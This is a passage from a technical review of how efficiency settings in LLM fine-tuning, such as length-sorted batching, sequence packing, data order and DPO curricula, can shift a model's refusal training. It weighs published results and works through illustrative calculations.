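Bai and colleagues concluded that sorting speeds up training "without a noticeable negative impact on performance". Sorting raised the score in 11 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it in 6, so there is no sign of general harm. But on LongBench-Chat, the test that matched the purpose of the training, the score fell by nearly half a point for one model and rose by nearly half a point for the other.

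LongBench-Chat has only 50 queries. If the difference between two models' scores on the same query has a standard deviation of 2.5 points (a plausible assumption on a ten-point scale), the mean difference has a standard error of about 0.35. Chance could then explain both changes, and it could also have hidden a larger one. GPT-4 scored the answers twice and the researchers averaged the results, but they reported no repeat runs or additional seeds. They acknowledge in the conference version that more test queries would make the results more stable.

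The paper is also inconsistent about how large a difference matters. It describes a gain of 0.45 on LongBench-Chat, from correcting the loss in packed training, as a significant improvement, but treats a drop of 0.47 from sorting, on the same model and test, as no noticeable harm. The instructions with the code on THUDM, the research group's GitHub account, recommend sorting for Llama and packing for ChatGLM. That advice makes sense only if the differences between methods are real, in which case sorting is not neutral on either model. If the differences are noise, the advice has little basis, and the test was too small to show that sorting is neutral.

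None of the nine tests measures refusals. TruthfulQA is the closest to a test of safety-relevant behaviour. Llama's TruthfulQA score rose by 2.7 points, a larger change than on any other general test, but ChatGLM3's fell by 0.9, so there is no clear pattern.

In the first version of their paper, Bai and colleagues call the separation of long and short batches "potentially disastrous" for training, a phrase they left out of the conference version. In both versions, they suggest that the many accumulation steps and the adaptability of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, prevented the harm they had expected. Since the sampler drew groups at random, each update combined 12 groups from different parts of the length ranking.

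That mixing was only partial. About 12% of the examples were long, so assuming that few ShareGPT conversations were that long, roughly 23% of updates made from 12 random groups would have contained no long examples. Updates made from 96 randomly chosen examples would almost always contain some. The experiment therefore tested moderate clustering by length. It provides little evidence about training without accumulation, or with a sampler that puts neighbouring micro-batches in the same update.

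### How the claim reached DPO

The DPO speed-ups in the first section come from Cho, who trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct across several machines, using more than 300,000 preference examples from the Tulu 3 dataset. Sorting accounted for most of the gain, since adding preference packing raised the speed by only another 23%.

Cho cites LongAlign as an experimental demonstration that sorting does not harm performance, but leaves out its explanation about accumulation and the differences between the two settings. In LongAlign, Bai and colleagues trained models of 6 to 13 billion parameters with SFT, whereas Cho used DPO on a model more than five times as large as the largest of these. Cho's large-scale experiment reports only speed, in examples per second. Cho's separate argument for packing, that it is designed to compute the same result as the ordinary format, does not apply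 to sorting.

The standard DPO loss sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, nevertheless describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized" and concludes that it avoids instabilities from batch composition and sequence length, which would make DPO less sensitive to batching than SFT. The study itself trains with a separate, length-normalized variant of the loss, which would be unnecessary if the standard loss were already normalized.

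Sorting by length can affect DPO only by changing how pairs are grouped into batches and the order of the updates. The trainer averages the loss over pairs, so a pair counts equally whether its batch contains long or short examples. A pair's loss also does not depend on the other pairs in its batch, so sorting leaves its gradient unchanged for any given set of weights. In SFT, averaging over tokens can give a token more weight in a batch of short examples, a problem that also occurs with gradient accumulation.

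Grouping could still matter, because models learn different things from long and short pairs. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that a 13-billion-parameter model's training behaviour and test results differed when it was trained with DPO on subsets of the same dataset with different response lengths. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues from the loss that pairs with a large difference in length influence DPO more and push the model towards learning a preference about length. Two short responses cannot differ much in length, so sorting would put the pairs with large differences in the batches of long examples. Neither study tested sorted batches, and training on sorted batches still uses all of the data in the end.

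No published experiment appears to have run DPO on the same model and data with and without sorting batches by length and then compared behaviour, let alone refusals.

### Older tests in translation and speech recognition

Researchers who trained smaller networks from scratch tested sorting directly, and several found that it lowered quality somewhat. Morishita, Oda and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study of Mini-Batch Creation Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, compared random batches with four kinds of sorting on English–Japanese and English–German translation. They shuffled the order of the batches in every case and started all runs from the same weights. On the Japanese data, sorting by the length of the translation and then of the source was fastest, cutting the time for one pass through the data from 8.08 to 4.30 hours.

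The effect on learning depended on the optimizer. With Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, models learned faster and ended up better when batches were random or sorted by source length than when they were sorted by translation length. The batching method made little difference with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't scale steps this way. Morishita and colleagues found that sentences of similar length also tended to share words, and they suggest that batches of similar sentences make training less stable. Their results fit poorly with the idea that an adaptive optimizer like Adam protects a model from the effects of sorting, although LongAlign's setting was very different.

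In *A Comparative Study of Batch Construction Strategies for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Doetsch, Golik and Ney (2017) varied how strictly they sorted recordings by length for a speech recognizer. Their own method shuffles the recordings, divides them into bins and sorts each bin by length, alternating between shortest first and longest first. The sorting is looser when there are more bins.

| Order of recordings | Recordings per second | Word error rate |
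|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0 | 8.9% |
| 256 sorted bins | 8.8 | 9.1% |
| 64 sorted bins | 10.0 | 9.5% |
| 8 sorted bins | 10.1 | 9.9% |
| Fully sorted | 10.2 | 10.2% |

The error rate rises with each step towards full sorting, and this pattern is less likely to be due to chance than a single difference would be. Sorting into 64 bins gave most of the speedup with about half of the added errors. The fully sorted run also kept the same order on every pass, so its result combines the effects of uniform batches and a fixed order.

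These recognizers and Morishita's translation models used recurrent networks, an older design. Later evidence from the Transformer, the design behind current language models, supports the same conclusion. *Self-Paced Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that an ordinary English–German Transformer translated worse as the lengths within each batch became more alike. A version that weighted examples by the model's own confidence did not have this problem.

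The effects may well be smaller in fine-tuning, which changes a model much less. But the older results make it unreasonable to assume without evidence that sorting is harmless. They also suggest that mixing groups was important to LongAlign's result, since the translation and speech studies did not report accumulating batches from different parts of the length range.

### Sorting in reinforcement learning

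The closest recent test comes from reinforcement learning, where the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the model early, using the answers that finish first, which are mostly short. The updated model then answers the remaining prompts, so each group of updates runs from short answers to long ones.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-32B on mathematics problems with this method and with an ordinary baseline. After 600 updates, the model trained on sorted batches scored higher on five of six tests, including MATH500 (79.2% against 76.2%) and the 2024 AIME competition (23.3% against 19.7%). It scored lower on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems (92.0% against 95.2%). An average over the six tests would hide this loss because it would show an overall improvement.

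The methods also differed in when they generated answers. The baseline generated 512 answers and then made four updates from them, so the later updates used answers from an outdated version of the model. The sorted method generated new answers for each update, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, they generated all the answers before sorting them, so later updates again used outdated answers, and the model learned more slowly than with the full method.

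When the trainer had to finish two batches of prompts before loading new ones, the model learned about as fast as the baseline. With eight, training got worse, and with no limit the model failed to improve because the trainer received only short answers. Ordinary length sorting still includes the long answers.

Sorting batches by length also affects some reinforcement-learning methods in a way that it doesn't affect DPO. Reinforce++, which the researchers used for the logic puzzles, calculates advantages as GRPO does, but compares each answer with the whole batch rather than only with other answers to the same question. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In a batch of short, easy problems where 90% of answers are right, a right answer gets an advantage of 0.33. In a batch of long, hard problems where 20% are right, it gets 2.0. If the trainer mixed the two batches equally,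 every right answer would get 0.90. Sorting by length therefore changes how strongly the trainer rewards the same answer, even before any weights have changed. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it doesn't compare answers across questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested logic and mathematics, but not refusals or other safety-relevant behaviour. They also attribute some of the benefit to the short-to-long order, which they see as a form of easy-to-hard training.

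### How sorting could affect refusals

If refusals are shorter than other responses, sorting will concentrate them in a few updates and leave the rest without any. The effect depends on how the trainer fills each update. Suppose that 6% of DPO pairs have a refusal as the chosen response, and that these pairs are spread evenly through the shortest fifth of the data. With 96 pairs per update, the average update contains 5.8 refusal pairs whatever the order.

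| How the trainer fills an update | Updates with no refusal pairs | Total movement of a "refusal weight" under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 96 random pairs | 0.3% | 100% |
| 12 random groups of 8 pairs, each sorted by length | 8% | 89% |
| 96 pairs of neighbouring length | 80% | 48% |

The last column follows from how Adam scales its steps. Consider a weight that only refusal pairs affect, and let $k$ be the number of such pairs in an update. If the weight's gradient is proportional to $k$, and Adam averages the squared gradient over many updates, the average step is proportional to

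$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}(k)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(k^2)}}.$$

Concentrating the refusals leaves the numerator the same but increases the denominator. Plain SGD has no such denominator, so the weight would move equally far in all three cases. This difference matches the direction of Morishita's finding that sorting matters more with Adam, though it may not be the cause of that finding.

The likely effect is smaller than 48%, because a real model's weights receive gradients from many kinds of pairs, which makes the denominator less dependent on refusals. DPO also has an opposing effect. It gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but when many similar refusals share an update, the trainer computes the weight of each pair before the model has learned from any of them. The calculation shows that sorting can weaken or strengthen refusal training without changing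 any example or its share of the data. It doesn't give the size of the change or establish whether it would be distinguishable from the 2-point spread between post-training seeds.

The argument also depends on the assumption that refusal pairs are short. Many refusals are a sentence or two, but others explain the reason and offer alternatives. Even a short refusal can be part of a long DPO pair, because the pair contains a second response. If the chosen response is a 40-token refusal and the rejected one is a 600-token harmful answer, a sampler that sorts by the longer response will place the pair among the long ones.

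Prompts count towards the length too. Cho reports that in Capybara, a preference dataset, the prompt averages 721 tokens and the longer response 469, so the ranking depends more on the prompt than on either response. In Orca, another preference dataset, the averages are 228 and 251. These averages do not separate refusals from other responses. Refusals of jailbreak prompts that wrap a request in a long story would rank higher, while refusals of blunt harmful questions would stay near the bottom. Sorting could then separate these two kinds of safety example.

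An engineer can check whether any of this applies to a particular dataset without training a model, by running the sampler, counting the safety pairs in each update, and comparing the counts with those from a random order. If the counts are similar, sorting by length does not affect refusals in this way. If most updates contain no safety pairs, the engineer can combine groups from random parts of the length ranking in each update, as in LongAlign, and keep most of the speed.

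## Curricula and the order of preference data

A curriculum is an order for training data, usually from easy examples to hard ones. Length-sorted batching can create one by accident, because sorting by length may also sort by difficulty or topic. Researchers who build curricula for DPO have measured how order affects the finished model, including, in one case, how often it complies with harmful requests.

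### Ranking pairs by difficulty

Most curricula for DPO count a pair as easy if one response is much better than the other. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, introduced one such method, Curri-DPO. They used datasets with four rated responses to each prompt and always took the best response as the chosen one. It forms an easy pair with the worst response and a hard pair with the second-best. They also tried replacing the ratings with the reference model's log-probabilities for the responses. Li and Zhang (2025), in *2D-Curri-DPO*, added prompt complexity as a second dimension of difficulty.

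Response length is a signal of difficulty that takes less compute to measure. A large difference in length can make a pair easy, since a model can tell the two responses apart without judging their content. But Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that this measure is disputed, and they used the model's own error instead. They trained copies of the model with DPO on random halves of the data, then measured each pair's DPO loss on copies that had not seen it. Pairs with higher loss also took the models longer to learn, with correlations above 0.92 for all four models tested.

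In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had the model answer each prompt before any DPO. A small text-comparison model then scored how similar that answer was to the safe and unsafe responses in the preference pair. The pair counted as easy if the answer was much closer to the safe response.

Measures of difficulty can disagree. Two almost equally good responses are a hard pair if difficulty is measured by ratings, but the model may already rank them correctly. A result based on one measure therefore may not hold for another.

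### One schedule, step by step

Kumar and colleagues call their own schedule Staged-Competence. It works as follows:

1. Rank all pairs from easy to hard and cut the ranking into three equal buckets.
2. Train on the easiest bucket, with the original model as the reference.
3. At first, draw batches only from the easiest pairs in the bucket, then widen the pool. After a fraction $s$ of the stage's steps, the pool holds about $\sqrt{s}$ of the bucket, so it reaches half the bucket after a quarter of the steps.
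4. At the end of the stage, freeze a copy of the model and use it as the reference for the next bucket.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the hardest bucket is finished.

Besides changing the order, updating the reference changes the loss, because DPO measures the margin against the reference. The growing pool also changes how often the trainer uses each pair. If it draws evenly from the pool, a pair at relative difficulty $d$ (0 for the easiest in the bucket, 1 for the hardest) comes up about $2(1-d)$ times as often as under ordinary shuffling. The easiest pairs appear about twice as often and the hardest almost never, so the schedule partly drops hard data.

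### Order and data selection in tests of helpfulness

Pattnaik and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with three preference pairs per prompt. The table compares four ways of training on the same pairs. The columns after MT-Bench give the percentage of the trained model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of the model before DPO, counting each tie as half a win.

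| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one run | 6.91 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| Easy to hard, one run | 7.04 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Easy to hard, three stages | 6.94 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Easy to hard, three stages, reference updated | 7.43 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |

Changing only the order raised the MT-Bench score slightly and lowered the other three scores. Most of the gain came from splitting the training into stages and updating the reference model. The comparison of order is also uncertain, because Pattnaik and colleagues at one point describe the "easy to hard, one run" models as trained on randomly mixed batches, which contradicts their account of the method. They also report no runs with additional training seeds.

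The reverse-order test is more informative. Tulu-13B scored lower when trained on the hard pairs first than when trained on the easy ones first, by 0.07 on MT-Bench and by 3.3 to 5.5 points on the three win rates. These four results are not independent evidence, because they all compare the same two models.

Gao and colleagues separated order from data selection more carefully. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, with three seeds and one pass over the data. They compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

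Models that started with easy pairs did better than those trained in random order, then got worse once training reached the hard pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to leaving out the hard pairs. If a developer sorts the data and keeps the best checkpoint, which comes before the hard pairs, the gain comes from data selection but can be mistaken for an effect of the curriculum.

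Gao and colleagues then tested why the hard pairs did harm, using Mistral-7B and the smaller dataset. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause. Mixing random pairs into every sorted batch did not help either, which counts against the idea that the model was forgetting the easy pairs. Changing the learning rate made no difference. In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model did best with 64% of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter one did best with 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs are too difficult for a small model to learn.

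Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reached different conclusions about both order and hard pairs. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by the gap in ratings and found that Llama-3-8B did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, when DPO went from easy to hard pairs than when the order was random. Their method, MixDPO, keeps the 7,387 hardest pairs but uses only the chosen responses, for SFT. It won 14.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for answer length, against 9.4% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, another helpfulness test, MixDPO won 16.6% and DPO won 20.4%. The DPO model came from another research group, so these scores do not isolate the effect of order. The different difficulty measures may explain some of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues.

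Dropping hard pairs is especially risky for safety. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropping them made DPO models worse on tests of trustworthiness. If the hardest pairs for a model include many borderline requests, a filter chosen to improve helpfulness could remove much of the refusal training data.

### Order alone in a test of refusals

Kumar and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the refusal training. They ran DPO on about 7,400 pairs, each with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Training made five passes over the data and updated only a small set of added weights. They used three seeds for each method.

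The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully, averaged over three test sets (SORRY-Bench, AdvBench and HEx-PHI).

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| Easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Growing pool, one stage | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Three stages with updated reference, shuffled within each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
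| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

The first two rows use the same pairs, loss, reference and number of updates, and differ only in the order of the pairs. Sorting them from easy to hard reduced harmful answers on all three models, by about 4 points on average, compared with almost 14 for the full method.

The reduction is clearly larger than the variation across seeds for Llama and Yi. On AdvBench, for example, Llama's rate fell from 15.6% to 8.5%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3 points. For Qwen, the standard deviation on AdvBench was 10.3 points under random order, so its smaller improvement could be due to chance.

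The order of the data barely affected the usual training metric, which is the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. This share changed by at most half a point on any model, and for Llama it fell from 88.9% to 88.6%. An engineer who tracked only this metric would have judged the two orders equivalent, although one produced a Llama model that complied with AdvBench requests almost twice as often as the other.

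Kumar and colleagues report over-refusal only for random order and Staged-Competence. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3% for Llama, stayed at 0.0% for Qwen and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% for Yi. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The full method therefore did not gain its safety by refusing everything, but these data don't show whether that is also true of the order-only models.

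The experiment has other limits as evidence about efficiency tricks. It did not include a hard-to-easy order, so the improvement may not have come from starting with easy pairs. Every pair was also about safety, whereas most pairs in an ordinary DPO dataset are about something else.

### Why order can matter in a single pass

Training on the same preference data in a different order can produce a different model, even if the trainer uses every example exactly once. Each gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier updates have changed.

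Take two batches, $A$ and $B$, and plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients at the starting weights $\theta$. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. After a step on $A$, the gradient of $B$ is approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two orders therefore lead to

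$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A,$$

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B.$$

The terms in $\eta$ are identical, so the difference comes from the second-order term:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

The effect of order is tiny when the learning rate is small, but it can build up when similar examples follow one another. Suppose refusal examples pull a single weight towards +1, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and compliance examples pull it towards −1, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

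| Order of examples | Final weight |
|---|---|
| One refusal, then one compliance | −0.01 |
| One compliance, then one refusal | +0.01 |
| Ten of each, alternating, refusal first | −0.05 |
| Ten refusals, then ten compliances | −0.42 |
| Ten compliances, then ten refusals | +0.42 |

If two kinds of example push a single weight in opposite directions, the weight ends up on the side of whichever came last. Fewer later updates can undo what a model learned from recent examples, which is one reason it may retain them better. The effect may be much weaker in real networks, which have billions of weights, because the two kinds of example need not compete for the same ones.

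A falling learning rate works in the opposite direction. Pattnaik and colleagues used a linear schedule with a warm-up over the first 10% of steps. If such a schedule falls to zero over a single run, the first third of the data gets 51% of the total learning rate, the middle third 37% and the last third 12%. Late examples still update the weights last, but the updates are much smaller. Training in separate stages usually restarts the schedule, which gives each block of data an equal share. This may partly explain why the staged runs did better than the single sorted run, though Pattnaik and colleagues did not test it.

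The order of whole training stages can also matter. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model on a series of reward models representing different users. When the researchers shuffled the stages without changing them or the training budget, the users' average satisfaction was lower in every case. Other researchers have shown that reordering the data, without changing any example, can steer what a network learns.

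### Where to put the safety examples

None of these DPO studies compared placing the same safety pairs early, late or evenly throughout a larger dataset. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two orders of two tuning stages, one that taught models to refuse harmful requests and one that taught them to decline questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. Putting the safety stage first gave high refusal rates on harmful requests but substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers. Putting it last gave both kinds of refusal without that damage. The early safety training lasted, although it should have worn off if later examples simply outweighed earlier ones. But the later stage also taught a form of refusal, so it may have reinforced the safety training.

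In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They began with text screened for safety, then added refusal examples and rewritten versions of harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. They tested the models with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, a search that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content.

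| Test | Best time to start |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| The same, after further tuning on harmless mathematics problems | about 20% |
| Harmful requests, SafeBeam | 0% |
| Compliance with harmless requests, ordinary sampling | 0% or 20%, by a small margin |

Introducing safety examples early did not visibly lower ability scores. The average across seven ability tests was 37.2% when safety examples started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with no safety examples. Models that started later also saw fewer safety examples. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that seeing more safety examples did not consistently make a model safer.

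A more serious problem is that the error bars on attack success seem to cover only repeated sampling of answers. Chang and colleagues found that two pretraining runs on the same text can produce models with quite different weaknesses, so with one run per start time, some of the differences could come from variation between runs. The results are also a poor guide to DPO, which is much shorter than pretraining and starts from a model that has already learned what a refusal is.

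### When an efficiency setting becomes a curriculum

An efficiency setting creates a curriculum when it links the content of examples to when they appear in training. Sorting by length does this if the sampler goes through the whole ranking in order, but not if it shuffles the sorted groups, since short and long groups then arrive at random times. The early Hugging Face sampler falls in between because it repeatedly goes from long examples to short ones. Each run lasts 50 updates without gradient accumulation, but only about four if each update combines 12 batches, which leaves the model little time to drift towards one kind of example.

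Some pretraining researchers deliberately order text by length. In *Dataset Decomposition*, Pouransari, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted text into buckets by length and filled each batch from a single bucket, following a length curriculum that repeated eight times. A 410-million-parameter model reached the best accuracy of ordinary training more than six times as fast. With the same number of training tokens, 1.1 trillion, its average accuracy was 2.4 points higher. The method also stopped unrelated documents from sharing a sequence, so these gains can't all be attributed to the curriculum. Still, Pouransari and colleagues treat the order of lengths as affecting what the model learns, which makes it hard to call that order a neutral detail in fine-tuning.

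Turning off shuffling can also create an accidental curriculum. An engineer might do this to read data from disk faster, which leaves the source datasets in the order they were combined. Suppose that safety pairs make up 6% of a DPO dataset and all come at the end. Under the linear schedule described above, they would receive about 0.4% of the total learning rate, compared with about 6% under random order, even though the software would show that the model had trained on every safety pair.

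To detect this, an engineer can count the safety pairs in each update, as for length sorting, but multiply each count by the update's learning rate before adding them up. If the total differs greatly from that of a shuffled run, that is a reason to reshuffle before training. A maximum length that discards long pairs needs a separate check because it removes data instead of reordering it, and Gao and colleagues found that removing data mattered more.

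## Several examples packed into one sequence

Packing, which joins examples to avoid padding, is the standard choice for training on long texts, according to *NSP* (2026), a paper on speeding up training with examples of different lengths. Unlike sorting by length, it can leave the mathematics of training unchanged, but only if the engineer controls four things:

| What packing can change | How it goes wrong | What prevents it |
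|---|---|---|
| Attention | Tokens draw on an unrelated example earlier in the sequence | A mask that keeps the examples apart |
| Position numbers | The second example starts at position 501, say, instead of 1 | Restarting the numbers for each example |
| Weight in the loss | An example counts for more or less depending on what shares its sequence | Weighting the loss explicitly |
| Examples per update | A batch of 32 sequences holds 130 examples, say, instead of 32 | Using fewer sequences per update |

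If the mask and position numbers are correct, the model computes the same loss for each example as it would for that example alone, apart from rounding. The mask does not affect how much each loss counts or how many examples share an update.

### Masks and position numbers

A token can normally attend to every earlier token in its sequence. In LongAlign, the 2024 study that also tested sorting, Bai and colleagues gave the attention software each example's start and end positions, so it computed attention only between tokens in the same example.

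Position numbers often matter less than the mask. The Llama and ChatGLM3 models in that study use rotary position encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens, not their absolute positions. Moving an example 500 places along leaves every distance inside it unchanged, so with a correct mask, restarting the numbers at each example makes no difference in exact arithmetic. However, some software works out the mask from the position numbers. Wang and Hegde (2024) relied on this when they used the attention library FlashAttention-3 in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*. In such a setup, an engineer who forgets to restart the numbers also loses the mask that separates the examples. A quick test is to change a word in the first example of a packed sequence and check that the token probabilities in the second stay the same.

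Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Packing Analysis*, separated packed examples only with an end-of-sequence token and relied on the model to learn that the earlier text was unrelated. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 200,000 single-turn conversations, the packed model did much worse than the padded one on MATH, a test of competition problems, which they gave with four worked examples in the prompt. They argue that packing created false multi-turn conversations in which the earlier turns never helped, so the model learned to make less use of context. Adding a small share of real multi-turn conversations, between 1/40 and 1/20, restored the score. A second single-turn dataset of the same size produced no drop, so the effect depends on the data. If their explanation is right, a model trained this way might also give less weight to safety rules at the start of a conversation, but they did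 not test that.

A mask also cannot repair examples that packing has cut in two. The simplest kind of packing joins all the text and cuts it at a fixed length, which can leave an instruction at the end of one sequence and its answer at the start of the next. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, packed shorter examples together without cutting them. The model trained with packing scored higher than the one trained without it on four of seven reasoning and coding tests, lower on two and the same on one. Hugging Face had earlier found that packing lowered performance, and *OpenThoughts* suggests that cutting examples was the likely cause.

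### How packing changes the weight of an example

Suppose a trainer packs $M$ examples into $K$ sequences. Example $i$ has $N_i$ target tokens, the response tokens that the model learns to imitate, and $L_i$ is the sum of their losses. If every example is to count equally, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{L_i}{N_i}.$$

But a trainer that averages the loss within each packed sequence, then averages over the sequences, computes

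$$\mathcal{L}' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{i \in k} L_i}{\sum_{i \in k} N_i}.$$

The table shows the difference for four invented examples in two sequences. The percentages are the weights on each example's average loss. The last column shows a third method, which averages over all target tokens in the batch.

| Example | Sequence | Target tokens | Equal per example | Packed, uncorrected | Equal per token |
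|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a long document | 1 | 300 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Refusal | 2 | 60 | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| Short conversation | 2 | 240 | 25% | 20% | 27% |
| Another short conversation | 2 | 300 | 25% | 25% | 33% |

Two of the answers have 300 target tokens each, but under uncorrected packing one counts twice as much as the other, only because its long document left no room for other examples in its sequence. The refusal gets one fifth of the weight it would have if every example counted equally.

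Bai and colleagues correct this by multiplying each $L_i$ by $K/(N_i M)$ and summing the results within each sequence instead of averaging them. For the refusal, the factor is $2/(60 \times 4)$, or 1/120. Averaging over the two sequences halves that to 1/240, so the refusal contributes $L_i/240$, a quarter of its mean loss of $L_i/60$.

They tested the correction on the same two models and data they used for sorting. Each update used 8 packed sequences averaging 12 examples each, which matched the 96 examples per update in their unpacked runs.

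| Test | ChatGLM3, packed | ChatGLM3, corrected | Llama-2, packed | Llama-2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat | 5.76 | 6.21 | 5.89 | 6.10 |
| Questions on one long document | 65.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| Questions on several documents | 45.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Summaries | 42.8 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| MT-Bench | 5.64 | 5.50 | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| ARC | 50.9 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
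| HellaSwag | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.5 | 52.5 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| MMLU | 47.2 | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.3 |

The correction raised the LongBench-Chat score by 8% for ChatGLM3 and 4% for Llama. On the other tests, it raised eight scores and lowered eight. Bai and colleagues conclude that the correction greatly improves performance on instructions about long texts, but the test is so small that chance could explain both gains. Uncorrected packing gives long examples extra weight, so it is also unexpected that the models trained that way did worse on long texts. Bai and colleagues suggest that the uneven weights made training less stable.

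Changes in packing also make loss an unreliable way to compare stages of training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report, warns against comparing loss levels across its SFT stages because each stage changed the sources, the packing and the mix of target tokens.

### Equal weight for what?

Counting every example equally is not always the right choice. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to write texts of more than 10,000 words, using packed sequences of about 32,000 tokens. LongAlign, which had the same lead author, gave each example equal weight. Under that method, a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. The researchers found that this hurt performance on long outputs, so they averaged the loss over all target tokens in the batch instead. They give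 no scores for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The choice of weighting could matter for refusals too. Suppose 6% of SFT examples are refusals of 60 tokens, and all other answers have 600 tokens. The refusals get 6% of the total weight if every example counts equally, but 0.6% if every token does.

The total may be the wrong thing to count, because the first few words often decide whether a model refuses. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If we count only the first token of each answer, refusals get 39% of the weight when examples count equally and 6% when tokens do. By either count, weighting tokens equally instead of examples gives refusals much less influence, even though the data are the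 same. An engineer who switches on packing may make this change without noticing.

Standard DPO avoids part of this problem because the trainer averages the loss over pairs, whatever their length. But if the trainer averages within each packed sequence first, a pair in a sequence of two pairs counts four times as much as a pair in a sequence of eight. Averaging over all pairs in the update removes the difference.

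### A DPO pair in one sequence

The ordinary format for DPO repeats the prompt, once before the chosen response and once before the rejected one. Wang and Hegde, like Cho in *Preference Packing*, process the prompt only once and put both responses after it. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a chosen response of 40 and a rejected one of 60, the layout is as follows:

| Part | Place in the sequence | Position numbers | Can draw on |
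|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1–100 | 1–100 | Earlier prompt tokens |
| Chosen response | 101–140 | 101–140 | The prompt and its own earlier tokens |
| Rejected response | 141–200 | 101–160 | The prompt and its own earlier tokens |

Storing the prompt once, followed by both responses, takes 200 tokens instead of 300. The mask must hide the chosen response from the rejected one, because DPO needs the probability of each response given the prompt alone. Even with rotary encoding, the position numbers of the rejected response must continue from the end of the prompt, or the response will start 40 places too far away. The trainer must also predict the first token of the rejected response from the end of the prompt, not from the end of the chosen response.

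Wang and Hegde number the pairs packed into a sequence and let a token attend to an earlier one only if both belong to the same pair. Tokens in the rejected response also cannot attend to the chosen response. The loss for each pair is then mathematically the same as in the ordinary format. Sharing the prompt made packed training 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast on six datasets.

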